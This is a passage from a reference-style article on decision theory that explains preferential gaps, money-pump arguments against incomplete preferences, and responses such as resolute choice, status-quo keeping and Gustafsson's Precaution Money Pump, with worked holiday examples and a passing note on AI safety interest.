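# Commitment and incomplete preferences: avoiding money pumps without completing the preferences

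## Preferential gaps and money pumps

Decision theory studies how agents (people, firms, machines) choose, or ought to choose, given what they want. Its standard model assumes that an agent ranks all its options from best to worst, with ties allowed. An agent has *incomplete preferences* when, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally desirable. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether such an agent can be rational. One reason for doubt is that the agent may make a series of choices, each acceptable in itself, and end up with something worse than it could have had at the start. A natural reply is that it can commit itself, by making a plan or by remembering what it has already turned down. Since the 1990s, researchers have debated whether commitment works, and whether an agent that relies on it still has incomplete preferences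 in any sense that matters. AI safety researchers have joined the debate because some expect capable AI systems to act as if they maximised a single utility function, and others hope to build systems that do not.

### What a preferential gap is

Suppose someone is choosing a holiday. Option A is a week in the mountains plus $100, and option B is a week at sea plus $100. A+ is the mountain week plus $110, and A− is the mountain week plus $90. B+ and B− are the sea week plus $110 and $90 respectively. A+ is a *sweetening* of A, which means it is the same as A except that it is certainly better in some respect the agent cares about. A− is a *souring* of A, which is the same except that it is certainly worse in some such respect.

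The basic notion is weak preference: X ≿ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the standard theory, defines three further relations from it:

- The agent *strictly prefers* X to Y (X ≻ Y) if X ≿ Y and not Y ≿ X.
- The agent is *indifferent* between X and Y (X ∼ Y) if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X.
- The agent has a *preferential gap* between X and Y (X ∥ Y) if neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X.

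Indifference is easy to confuse with a preferential gap, since in both cases the agent has no preference to act on and has to pick. Gustafsson points out that if an agent has standard preferences, merely relabelling all its indifferences as gaps would make no practical difference. A gap differs from indifference in how the agent responds to a small improvement.

If an agent is indifferent between A and B, prefers A+ to A, and has transitive preferences (whenever X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, also X ≿ Z), it must prefer A+ to B. Transitivity gives A+ ≿ B, because A+ ≿ A and A ≿ B. If B ≿ A+ also held, then A ≿ B and B ≿ A+ would give A ≿ A+, which contradicts the preference for A+ over A. So any sweetening of A, even ten dollars, makes an indifferent agent prefer the sweetened option to B. Many people choosing between mountains and sea would respond differently. They have no preference between A and B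 and prefer A+ to A, but they still have no preference between A+ and B. Their lack of preference between A and B is a preferential gap rather than indifference.

This is the sweetening test. A gap must survive some improvements to an option, but not all of them. For example, $10 may leave the holidaymaker as torn as before, while $5,000 settles the matter. Gustafsson stipulates this, so a supposed gap that the smallest sweetening would close counts, for practical purposes, as indifference. A gap is also different from not having thought about the comparison yet. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats a preference as a disposition to rank two things in a certain way if one were to compare them, and says an agent has a gap when it would compare them and still rank neither at least as high as the other.

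According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at the test in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce presented a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Philosophers often meet it through Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career would not settle the choice. Ruth Chang named the general pattern the Small Improvement Argument. Raz and Chang were writing about value, or which career *is* better, and there the argument has several rival readings: perhaps one career is better and we cannot tell which, perhaps "better" is vague and this is a borderline case, or perhaps, as Chang holds, the careers stand in a fourth relation, "on a par". Those disputes matter less for preferences, because treating options as incommensurable is enough to get people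 into the trouble described below. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) applies the same test to a mother torn between a beach holiday with her children and a painting course, and observes that people often treat options as incommensurable whether or not they are.

### Completeness, and what replaces the single utility function

Completeness is the axiom that for any two options X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. An agent that satisfies it always prefers one option or is indifferent between them, so it has no preferential gaps. Together with Transitivity, Independence and Continuity, Completeness implies that the agent's preferences fit *expected utility theory*. This means that some function u assigns a number to every outcome so that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high a probability-weighted average of u.

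No single function of this kind can describe the torn holidaymaker, who prefers neither A nor B to the other. Neither u(A) nor u(B) could be larger, so they would have to be equal. The holidaymaker does prefer A+ to A, so u(A+) would have to exceed u(A), and therefore also u(B). But that would mean the holidaymaker prefers A+ to B, which they do not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers do not regard Completeness as a requirement of rationality, because they think rationality governs the judgements an agent has and does not oblige it to have one on every question. Most decision theorists do ask that it be *possible* to fill in the missing judgements without breaking the other rules. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, gives more practical grounds for dropping the axiom: an observer may have only partial information about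 what someone prefers, a person's powers of discrimination have limits, and a "decision maker" may really be several people who disagree. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that much of the standard theory has a parallel without it. In an example of his, which Gustafsson retells, a drinker prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. The drinker may have a gap over a whole range of probabilities in between, rather than an exact probability at which the preference flips.

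What can take the place of the single function is a set of them. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that if preferences over lotteries satisfy Independence and a mildly strengthened form of Continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that

X ≿ Y if and only if the expected utility of X is at least that of Y for *every* u in U.

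(Their proof assumes transitivity and a compact space of prizes, a technical condition that any finite list of prizes meets.) The holidaymaker needs only two functions. The first assigns 300 to the mountains and 200 to the sea, the second does the reverse, and both assign 1 to each dollar.

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A+ (mountains, $110) | 410 | 310 |
| A (mountains, $100) | 400 | 300 |
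| A− (mountains, $90) | 390 | 290 |
| B (sea, $100) | 300 | 400 |

Both functions rank A+ above A and A above A−, so the agent has those strict preferences. The functions disagree about how B compares with each of the three mountain weeks, so the agent has gaps there. According to the table, the gap between A and B remains if A is improved by less than $100, because the second function still ranks B higher. Above $100, both functions rank the mountains higher. At exactly $100, the second function gives a tie while the first ranks the mountains higher, which is a strict preference under the rule of Dubra and colleagues. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, works with sets in which every function must respect every strict preference, and under a rule that requires strict agreement this case would still be a gap. The difference doesn't affect the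 holiday example. Evren likens the agent that Dubra and colleagues describe to a coalition whose members respect the Pareto rule, so that it ranks one option above another only if the move makes some member better off and none worse off.

A single function can still respect all the agent's strict preferences. For example, averaging the two columns gives 350 for both A and B and 360 for A+. Dubra and colleagues use a similar method, a weighted sum of members of the set, to prove that such a function always exists in their setting. But the average describes a different agent, one that is indifferent between A and B and prefers A+ to B. Its preferences are a *completion* of the original ones, a complete ranking that keeps every strict preference and fills every gap, and nobody could tell from it where the gaps had been.

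### The single-souring money pump

The main argument for Completeness concerns sequences of choices, which decision theorists draw as *decision trees*. Each node is a point where the agent must choose, the branches are the options there, and the tips are final outcomes, described to include everything the agent cares about. A *plan* specifies what to choose at every node the agent might reach. A *money pump* is a tree in which an agent ends up with something worse than it could have kept for free. It counts against the agent's preferences only if the agent knew the whole tree in advance, since losing out to someone better informed doesn't show irrationality.

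Cyclic preferences give the clearest case of a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B by more than $10, B to C, and C to A, where C is a third holiday, a week in a city with $100. The agent holds A, and a trader offers to go away for $10, which would leave it with A−. If it refuses, he will offer to swap A for B, and if it refuses again, A for C. The agent reasons backward from the last offer, where it would take C because it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with C, and it prefers B, so it would accept that offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave it with B, and it prefers A−. It pays the $10, although it would have kept A for free by turning down all three offers.

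For preferential gaps the simplest tree is the single-souring money pump, which Gustafsson credits to Chang. The holidaymaker with the gap holds A and faces two nodes:

1. Keep A, or move on to the second node.
2. Choose between B and A−.

The trader offers to swap the agent's mountain booking (A) for the sea booking (B), and then to swap it back for a $10 fee (A−). The agent has three plans, which lead to A, B and A−. The third is a *dominated plan*, since the agent strictly prefers A to A−. But the agent's preferences alone don't rule this plan out. At the first node, it has no preference for A over B, so moving towards B seems acceptable. At the second, it has a preferential gap between B and A−, so paying to swap back seems acceptable too. If it makes both swaps, it has paid $10 to return to its original booking.

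An agent with complete preferences does not end up with A− in the same tree. If it is indifferent between A and B, it prefers B to A− and will not pay to swap back. If it prefers B to A, it swaps A for B and keeps B. If it prefers A to B, it keeps A because it can see that swapping leads only to options it likes less.

John Broome's version of the case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in its entry on dynamic choice, has higher stakes. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Abraham cannot weigh obedience against Isaac's life, so setting out seems defensible, and so does turning back at the foot of the mountain. But turning back is definitely worse than never setting out, because by then the journey has damaged the trust between father and son.

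A money pump is *forcing* if the agent's preferences require every step that leads to the loss. It is *non-forcing* if none of those steps is irrational but the preferences leave the agent free to avoid at least one of them. Gustafsson traces the distinction to a 2010 paper he wrote with Nicolas Espinoza. The pump against circular preferences is forcing, but this one is non-forcing, because the holidaymaker could have kept A, or could have gone to sea, without acting against any preference. The trader therefore can't count on making money, and may only end up having exchanged a sea booking for a mountain one. The agent still risks a loss, though. If it settled each gap by tossing a coin, it would end with A− one time in four, and it would have known beforehand that this could happen. Gustafsson does not rest the case for Completeness on this pump, and constructs a longer, forcing one, the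 Precaution Money Pump, for that purpose.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Whether the holidaymaker loses the $10 depends on how they connect one choice to the next, and three ways of doing this are well known.

A *naive* agent considers all the plans available to it, chooses one whose outcome it finds acceptable, and takes the first step without asking whether it will carry the plan through. At the first node, it rejects A− because A is available and better. It may choose B and move on. At the second node, A is no longer available and none of the remaining options is better than A−, so the agent now finds A− acceptable.

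A *sophisticated* agent uses backward induction, as the agent with circular preferences did. It predicts what it would choose at later nodes and treats the earlier choice as a choice between the predicted results. Because of the gap, the agent's preferences do not determine whether it would take B or A− at the second node, so it cannot firmly predict that choice and reason back from it. It could keep A to be safe, but it would then give up B, which it had no objection to.

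A *resolute* agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even where it would choose otherwise had it not adopted the plan. If it moved on in order to go to sea, it goes to sea. In the circular case resoluteness demands a lot, because an agent that planned to refuse all three offers must turn down C at the last one while preferring C to what it holds. With a preferential gap it demands much less. At the second node the holidaymaker does not prefer A− to B, so keeping to the plan never requires acting against a preference. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this milder policy the Conservative Approach, on which an agent follows the plan it adopted as long as it does not prefer to depart from it.

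The policy saves the $10, apparently without changing the agent's preferences. But an agent that reliably takes B over A− after giving up A behaves, at that node, exactly like an agent that prefers B to A−. This raises the question of whether the agent can keep to its earlier choices without thereby coming to prefer one option to the other.

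## Early answers: keeping the status quo or keeping a plan

The single-souring pump first appeared in philosophy as an argument about value. Chang, in her 1997 *Introduction* to a collection of essays on incommensurability, defended *comparativism*, the view that a choice between two things is justified only if they can be compared in the respect that matters to the choice. For example, the judge of a piano competition must be able to say how the pianists compare in musical talent, and can't defend the result by saying that the winner played the judge's favourite Chopin. Several contributors disagreed. Joseph Raz held that reason narrows the options to the eligible ones and the will then picks among them. On his view, a person can be justified in choosing either of two incomparable options, because both are eligible.

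Chang replied with an example. Someone is about to drink a hot, freshly brewed cup of tea (A) when you offer to swap it for your coffee (B). Suppose the tea and the coffee are incomparable in taste. If choices between incomparable things can be justified, the drinker may be justified in swapping. You then offer to swap the coffee for another cup of tea (A−), which is less hot and less fresh. This tea is also incomparable with the coffee, so the drinker may be justified in swapping again. They end up with tea they think is less tasty than the tea they started with. No money changes hands, so Chang called the victim a "merit pump". She warned that the same pattern, repeated across many options and values, would leave people with "lives barely worth living", and she challenged her opponents to explain how practical reason prohibits this without inventing a rule just for the purpose.

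### Chang's constraint on later choices

Chang faced the same problem, because she thinks that many hard choices are between items *on a par*, which are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. Parity survives small improvements, just as incomparability does, so B can be on a par with both A and A+. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005), Chang considered someone who chooses B over A+ and then A over B. Each choice looks permissible on its own, but the person ends up with A when they could have had A+. Her answer was that someone who has chosen B over A+ may not then choose A over B, although they could have chosen A if they had never faced the earlier choice.

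She used this to distinguish three ways in which either of two options might be permissible:

- If the options are equally good, the agent may choose either, whatever else it has chosen.
- If they are incomparable, reason gives no answer about which to choose.
- If they are on a par, the agent may choose either, subject to its other choices.

She took the last of these as evidence that parity is a fourth relation beside better, worse and equally good. She added in a footnote that incomparable options can also lead to a money pump, but that this is a different puzzle, because the loss comes from choices that reason doesn't address rather than choices it permits.

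The constraint blocks the pump, but it is less clear why anyone should accept it. The philosopher Joshua Gert, to whom Chang was replying, had proposed that an item's value covers a range of points, and that an agent must not choose in ways that commit it to inconsistent points. On a natural reading, someone who takes B over A+ treats B as worth at least as much as A+, and so more than A, which means they can't then take A over B. Chang objected that Gert's constraint was "free-floating", whereas for believers in parity the constraint is part of what it is to value two things as on a par. It's hard to see how much this explains, since someone who doubts that past choices should matter will also doubt that valuing things properly includes letting them matter.

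Gert's version also seems to require more than Chang's. An agent that always chose as if each option had one fixed value-point would, over time, act on a complete ranking. Under Chang's constraint, an agent that has chosen B over A+ may not then take A, but nothing in her argument stops it from going back to A+.

Peterson (2007), in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice*, argued that anyone who treats two items as on a par can fall victim to a money pump, given a few plausible premises, mainly that value guides choice. Gustafsson points out that this argument tacitly assumes that the agent considers each trade by itself. An agent who accepted Chang's constraint would refuse the losing trade, so Peterson's conclusion depends on whether the agent may still choose either item regardless of earlier choices.

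### Abraham and the force of an intention

John Broome's case of Abraham has the same structure as Chang's tea, but nobody is making offers. Staying at home is A, sacrificing Isaac is B, and turning back at the foot of the mountain, with the trust between father and son damaged, is A−. Abraham's loss if he turns back doesn't depend on an exploiter or on money, so the same kind of loss can happen to anyone who faces a hard choice in stages.

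Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, denied that Abraham's decision to sacrifice Isaac gave him a reason to do it. Such a reason might have tipped the balance at the foot of the mountain, giving him grounds not to turn back. Broome's main argument was the *bootstrapping objection*: people can't create reasons for themselves just by forming intentions. If they could, someone could make a foolish act obligatory simply by deciding to do it.

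On Broome's account, intentions still matter because rationality requires a person's states of mind to fit together. Someone who intends an end and believes some means is necessary for it is required to intend the means. It doesn't follow that they have a reason to take the means, since the end may not be worth pursuing. The requirement is strict, but it governs only the relation between the two intentions. In the same way, someone who intends to do something must do it unless they deliberately repudiate the intention, which they don't need a reason to do.

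This gives Abraham some protection against ending up with A−. Once he has decided to sacrifice Isaac, it is irrational for him to drift into turning back without repudiating that decision. But if he stops at the foot of the mountain and deliberately changes his mind, he violates no requirement in Broome's account, even though he still ends up with A−.

This weakness has an attractive side. A stronger rule would forbid Abraham to spare his son, because he set out that morning when he could have stayed at home. The damage to their trust is small compared with Isaac's life, and many people will find it strange that Abraham may not turn back just because he once had a slightly better option. It is easy to say that one should stick to one's choice of holiday or hot drink, but the Abraham case shows that this is harder to accept when the stakes are high.

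### Resolute choice

Broome wrote his essay for a volume in honour of David Gauthier, who thought that plans bind more firmly than this. The other main defender of that view was Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

McClennen gave a practical argument for resoluteness. A sophisticated agent that foresees a later change of course can sometimes prevent it by giving something up, as Ulysses gave up his freedom of movement when he had his crew tie him to the mast. A resolute agent gets the same result without the sacrifice. McClennen concluded that resolute agents do better by their own standards, and that this counts in favour of regarding resoluteness as rational. But his view requires rejecting a principle that many decision theorists accept, that an agent at a later node should choose exactly as it would if the decision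 problem had started there.

Gauthier also defended keeping to plans. Roughly, he argued that an agent should carry out its plan if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. This test distinguishes plans that have gone wrong from plans that the agent would merely prefer not to carry out when the time comes.

Critics usually ask both philosophers why an agent should keep to a plan when it now prefers to do something else. That question is hard to answer when the agent has circular preferences, but it doesn't arise for the holidaymaker, who never comes to prefer A− to B. A critic can still ask why the holidaymaker shouldn't abandon a plan to go to sea. McClennen's practical answer is that people who keep their plans avoid paying $10 for nothing.

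Explaining how a plan makes the holidaymaker better off takes some care, because they can't say that B is better than A. Suppose that without a plan they would settle each gap by tossing a fair coin, and so get A half the time, B a quarter of the time and A− a quarter of the time. The first of the two utility functions used earlier assigns 400 to A and 300 to B, the second does the reverse, and both assign 10 less to A− than to A. The lottery's expected utilities are therefore 372.5 and 322.5. Planning to go to sea gives 300 and 400, which is worse on the first function and better on the second, so that plan alone doesn't clearly beat having no plan.

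The holidaymaker could instead be resolute, using a random device at the start that gives A with probability three quarters and B with probability one quarter, and then keeping to the result. The expected utilities are 375 and 325. On both utility functions, this policy is $2.50 better than tossing coins along the way, because it avoids a one-in-four chance of paying the $10 fee. In this sense the holidaymaker gains from resoluteness without having to decide whether mountains are better than sea.

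### Keeping the status quo

Economists came to the same problem from evidence about how people trade. People often keep what they have when a standard model predicts a swap, and they ask more to give something up than they would have paid to get it (the *endowment effect*). Behavioural economists usually explain such findings by letting preferences change with ownership. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objected that this treats one person with different possessions as a set of different agents. Many claims about preferences then become untestable, and there is no way to judge whether a decision made the person better or worse off, because the standard of comparison changes with each trade.

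Mandler proposed that a person's preferences can stay the same if they are incomplete. A person with incomplete preferences keeps what they have unless someone offers them something they prefer.

Suppose the holidaymaker holds the mountain booking and will swap only if neither of their two utility functions ranks the result lower. The first function scores the sea week 100 lower than the mountain week, so they will swap only if they also get at least $100. They would also require at least $100 to swap the sea booking for the mountain one, because the second function scores the mountain week 100 lower. An observer who assumed complete preferences would conclude that the holidaymaker's tastes had changed with the booking, although both functions stayed the same.

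The policy protects the holidaymaker because each swap gives them something they prefer to what they had. Preference is transitive, so after any number of swaps they hold either what they started with or something they prefer to it. In the single-souring pump, they start with A and refuse B. If they had been holding B, they would have refused A−. They never make the swaps that the pump depends on, and they don't need to know which offers are coming.

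Their choices nevertheless look irrational to someone who reads preferences off behaviour. Consider three separate occasions:

1. They hold B and refuse A+.
2. They hold A and accept A+.
3. They hold A and refuse B.

If every choice revealed a preference, the holidaymaker would like B at least as much as A+, prefer A+ to A, and like A at least as much as B. These preferences would violate transitivity. But the holidaymaker has lost nothing on any of these occasions, and their actual preferences contain no cycle. The title of Mandler's (2005) *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* refers to this kind of pattern.

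The argument depends on distinguishing two meanings of "preference", which Mandler (2025) sets out in *The Rationality of Choice*, a later restatement of his view. A person can have incomplete preferences without coming to harm if preferences are judgements about their own welfare, and may have intransitive preferences without harm if preferences are whatever they choose. (Completeness is almost trivial on the second meaning, since a person who has to choose always chooses something.) Economists who use the word in both senses can easily think they have defended both Completeness and Transitivity, when they have defended each for a different kind of preference. Mandler's *Introduction: Marginal Utility Matters* (2025), from the same book, suggests how this happened. Nineteenth-century economists thought that people compared amounts of pleasure, which explained why they could rank any two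 options. Later economists kept the ranking but dropped the psychology that had explained it.

The status-quo keeper avoids the pump but has not completed their preferences in all but name. No complete ranking explains why they refuse B when they hold A and refuse A+ when they hold B, because it would have to place A at least as high as B, B at least as high as A+, and A+ above A. So the gap remains visible in what they do, provided that someone observes them from more than one starting point. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, used this connection between gaps and trading to tell gaps from indifference, which behaviour in a single choice can't do. Some sequences of trades can leave an agent with something worse if it has gaps between the options it trades, but none can if it is indifferent between them.

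Other policies protect an agent but make it act as if its preferences had no gaps. Mandler mentions people who can't decide and therefore take the safest option, the one with the most desirable worst case. One way to apply this to the holidaymaker is to score each option by the lower of its two utilities. A+ then scores 310, A and B score 300, and A− scores 290. The holidaymaker will never choose A− over B, but they have adopted a completion of their preferences. They now act as if they were indifferent between mountains and sea, and would choose the mountains if that option were even slightly improved.

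A later paper, *Choices without preferences* (2025), separates the theory of what people prefer from an "implementation theory" of how they choose when their preferences don't settle the matter. People can implement incomplete preferences conservatively, as Mandler's agents do. They can also be *coherently arbitrary*, which roughly means settling a question arbitrarily and then choosing in line with that answer. The paper attributes the endowment effect to conservative implementation, whereas the usual explanation is that people weigh losses more heavily than gains when they evaluate their options. It also finds a role for the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it, which textbooks treat as a mistake.

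The status-quo policy works only where there is a status quo, and someone choosing a first career may not have one. It can also be unclear what the status quo is. Abraham would have been safe if he had treated staying at home as the status quo and never set out. But once he is at the foot of the mountain, staying at home is no longer possible. If the status quo is the journey he is on, he should go up and kill Isaac. If the status quo is Isaac being alive, he should turn back, which leaves him with A−.

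### Memory and foresight

These policies make different demands on an agent.

| Policy | What the agent must remember | What it must foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo unless offered something preferred | Nothing beyond what it now holds | Nothing |
| Never choose something worse than an option already turned down | The options it turned down | Nothing |
| Act on an intention until one repudiates it | The intention | Enough to form the intention |
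| Adopt a plan and keep to it | The plan | The choices the plan covers |

The second policy is a general form of Chang's constraint, and the generality matters when there are more than two swaps. Suppose the holidaymaker swaps the mountains for the sea, the sea for a week in a city, and the city for the mountains minus $10, with a gap at every swap. If they remember only the last option they gave up, they will compare A− with the sea, find a gap, and accept. To refuse A−, they have to remember A, which they gave up two swaps earlier.

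Foresight matters when the agent can reach a good option only through one that it doesn't prefer to what it has. Suppose the trader offers the holidaymaker B in exchange for A, and will then offer anyone holding B a free swap to A+. Keeping A is now a dominated plan, since the holidaymaker could have had A+. A status-quo keeper who judges each offer as it comes will refuse B and never receive the second offer. Remembering rejected options doesn't help, because no choices remain after refusing B. An agent that looks at all its plans in advance can see that keeping A is dominated and accept the swap to B. The status-quo policy guarantees that the agent never ends up with something worse than it started with, which is a weaker guarantee than never carrying out a dominated plan.

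Foresight isn't enough without memory. Someone who plans to go to sea, gives up the mountains, and then forgets both the plan and the booking they gave up will have no basis for choosing between B and A−. Memory can also help when the trader's offer of A− comes as a surprise. A resolute agent may have no plan that covers the offer, but someone who remembers giving up A can still refuse it.

Critics have attacked memory-based policies for letting an agent's choice between available options depend on an option it can no longer have. Gustafsson objects that A is a sunk cost by the second node of the pump.

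## Gustafsson's case against preferential gaps and against plans

The sunk-cost objection is one step in Gustafsson's longer argument that preferential gaps are irrational. Much of his book depends on that argument. His case for Completeness uses none of the other axioms of expected utility theory, but his case for Transitivity assumes Completeness, and his case for Independence assumes both. If a rational agent can have preferential gaps, he needs new arguments for Transitivity and Independence. To show that gaps are irrational, he needs a money pump that a careful agent with gaps can't avoid, and a reason why the agent may not escape by keeping to a plan.

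### From the single-souring pump to a rule of precaution

A trader can't rely on the single-souring pump, because an agent that moves on from A may simply take B. But an agent that moves on and takes A− has still paid for something it could have kept for free, and Gustafsson asks which of its two choices was the mistake. His answer uses four principles:

1. Moving on and then taking A− is irrational as a sequence, because A was available at the start (the Irrationality of Single Sourings).
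2. If the agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, an irrational sequence contains at least one irrational choice (the Principle of Rational Decomposition).
3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from there (Decision-Tree Separability).
4. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent in fact does later (the Principle of Future-Choice Independence).

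At the second node, A is no longer available and the agent has no preference between B and A−, so by Separability taking A− is not irrational. The mistake must therefore have been moving on from the first node. By Future-Choice Independence, moving on is a mistake even if the agent then takes B, so the agent should keep A.

Gustafsson calls the general rule Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, or minimal precaution for short. Suppose an agent that knows its decision tree can either take X now or move on to a choice between Y and a souring of X. The rule says it must take X now unless it prefers Y to the soured X. An agent that follows this rule never loses money in the single-souring pump.

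In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson had earlier held a more lenient view, that moving on is irrational if the agent later takes A− but permissible if it later takes B. He gave this view up because it makes the rationality of an earlier choice depend on a later one. An agent deciding whether to move on would have to know what it was going to choose later before it could apply the standard.

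Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed a counterexample to Rational Decomposition. Suppose an agent is undecided between two complete rankings. One favours the sea and puts B above A above A−, while the other favours the mountains and puts A above A− above B. The sea ranking supports swapping A for B, and the mountain ranking supports swapping B for A−, so neither swap seems irrational. But both rankings put A above A−, so making both swaps is irrational. Gustafsson replies that a rule against the sequence can't guide an agent that breaks no rule at any particular moment. One could answer that the rule forbids the choice that completes the sequence. This answer keeps Rational Decomposition, since the sequence now contains an irrational choice, but it gives up Separability.

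Gustafsson also defends precaution less formally. Moving on has a possible downside, because the agent might end with A−, and no upside, because the agent doesn't prefer B to A. This would be convincing if the agent were indifferent between A and B, since any chance of A− would then make moving on worse, but it is less convincing if the agent has a preferential gap. Suppose the agent thinks that, if it moves on, it will take A− with probability q and B otherwise. On the earlier utility function that favours the mountains, keeping A scores 400 and moving on scores 300 + 90q, so keeping A always scores higher. On the one that favours the sea, keeping A scores 300 and moving on scores 400 − 110q, so moving on scores higher unless q is at least 10/11. So unless the agent thinks it about 91 per cent likely that it will pay to swap back, it has a gap between keeping A and moving on, and its preferences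 give it no reason to be cautious.

This criticism does not apply to the formal derivation, which assumes nothing about the agent's beliefs. Gustafsson accepts that the result may seem puzzling when the agent is certain it would take B, perhaps because it always settles gaps by a known rule. But this certainty would block the derivation only if breaking the rule at the second node were irrational, which would again contradict Separability.

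### The Precaution Money Pump

Minimal precaution makes a forcing pump possible. The holidaymaker again holds A. The one new option is A−−, the mountain week with $80. Gustafsson gives the agent up to four choices:

1. Take A−, or go on.
2. Take A−−, or go on.
3. Take B, or go on.
4. Choose between A and B−.

The trader first offers to go away for $10. If the holidaymaker refuses, the trader will ask for $20, then offer the sea booking in a straight swap, and finally offer it for a $10 fee. The holidaymaker knows all this in advance and can keep A for free by refusing every offer.

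The holidaymaker reasons backward. At node 4, they have a preferential gap between A and B−, a souring of B, so neither choice is irrational. At node 3, they can take B or move on to node 4. They don't prefer A to B−, so minimal precaution requires them to take B.

Going on from node 2 would therefore lead to B, so the choice there is in effect between B and A−−. The holidaymaker has a preferential gap between these two as well, so neither option is irrational. At node 1, they can take A− or move on to that choice. Minimal precaution requires them to take A−, because moving on could leave them with A−−, a souring of A−, and they don't prefer B to A−. They pay the $10, although they could have kept A for free.

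The fee protects the holidaymaker only from their own later choices. They pay $10 because they might otherwise pay $20. They might pay $20 because they no longer expect to keep A, since precaution would make them give it up at node 3. An agent guided throughout by the utility function that favours the mountains would refuse all four offers, while one guided by the function that favours the sea would refuse both fees and take B at node 3. Paying is therefore never the best choice under either function. Gustafsson concludes that the gap is irrational, because an agent that has the gap and satisfies his other principles must do something it disprefers to an available alternative. A defender of gaps can instead conclude that rationality does not require a rule of caution that makes people pay for nothing.

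Backward induction is controversial because it often assumes that an agent would go on choosing rationally even after an irrational choice. Gustafsson shows that the pump doesn't need this assumption. If the holidaymaker could reach all four nodes without choosing irrationally, they would be rational at each of them. But the reasoning above shows that going on from node 3 is irrational, so they can't rationally reach all four. If they could rationally reach node 3 but not node 4, they would take B at node 3, might take either option at node 2, and would have to take A− at node 1, so they couldn't rationally reach node 3. In the last case, they could rationally reach node 2 but not node 3. They would then take A−− at node 2, which makes it irrational not to take the cheaper A− at node 1. So going on from node 1 is irrational in every case.

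The loss can also be much larger than $10. If the gaps persist despite small differences in money, a trader can chain many rounds of the pump, with payments that shrink each round, and ask for a large sum at the start to cancel the whole series.

Gustafsson has continued to rely on the result. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider people who care whether their evidence is ambiguous. They may, for example, prefer a bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls to a bet on either colour from an urn whose proportions they don't know. On some theories such people have complete preferences, and the paper constructs a new money pump for them. On other theories, including those of Isaac Levi and Truman Bewley, their preferences are incomplete, and here the paper cites Gustafsson's own work against gaps. Its wider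 case against caring about ambiguity therefore depends partly on that work.

### Decision-Tree Separability

Besides the four principles behind minimal precaution, the argument for Completeness has these premises:

| Premise | Content |
|---|---|
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least at nodes it can reach without choosing irrationally |
| Principle of Unexploitability | A rational agent that knows its decision tree does not pay for what it could keep for free |
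| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | Every gap survives a souring of at least one of the two options |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If a gap survives a souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other |
| Principle of Preferential Invulnerability | Preferences are irrational if they would force an otherwise rational agent into exploitation in some possible situation |
| Possibility | An agent could face the Precaution Money Pump |

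The Irrationality of Single Sourings, Rational Decomposition and Future-Choice Independence serve only to derive minimal precaution, so anyone who accepts minimal precaution directly does not need them. Weak Insensitivity to Souring is a stipulation about what counts as a preferential gap, and the holidaymaker's gap satisfies the symmetry condition. Most people who think commitment solves the problem reject Separability.

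The outcome changes if they are right. Suppose rationality forbids choosing something worse than an option one has already turned down. At node 4, the holidaymaker must refuse B−, because they turned down B at node 3. At node 2, they must refuse A−−, because they turned down A− at node 1. Going on from node 1 can now lead only to A or B. They prefer A to A−, and they don't prefer A− to B, so going on has a possible upside and no downside. They therefore refuse to pay the $10, by the same cautious reasoning that led them to pay it before. Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen later proposed rules for AI agents under which earlier options also matter.

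Gustafsson defends Separability by arguing that only the agent's preferences between its remaining options should guide its choice. He considers an agent that assumes its past choices were rational. After giving up A, this agent would conclude that it must take B, since taking A− would make its first choice foolish. Gustafsson replies that A is a sunk cost by then, and asks why the agent should still care whether its first choice was rational. He adds that an agent left with A− should regret giving up A, but has no reason to regret turning down B, since it doesn't prefer B to A−.

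The comparison with sunk costs is only partly fair. In the textbook case, someone sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive, although they would rather leave. A holidaymaker who refuses A− because they gave up A isn't choosing something they like less, since they don't prefer A− to B. The point about regret also depends on why they gave up A. If they did so in order to go to sea, they can reasonably regret not having gone. But Gustafsson needs only the claim that taking A− isn't a mistake, not the claim that taking B is one. Nothing in the film example shows that taking A− is a mistake.

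A question posted on a web forum, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, puts the doubt more bluntly. It targets the simplest pump against circular preferences, in which the agent treats each trade as its last. Gustafsson also finds that pump unconvincing and replaces it with one that works against agents with foresight. Separability allows an agent to remember everything that has happened, but the agent may not treat an option as irrational because of alternatives it can no longer have.

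### Six versions of resolute choice

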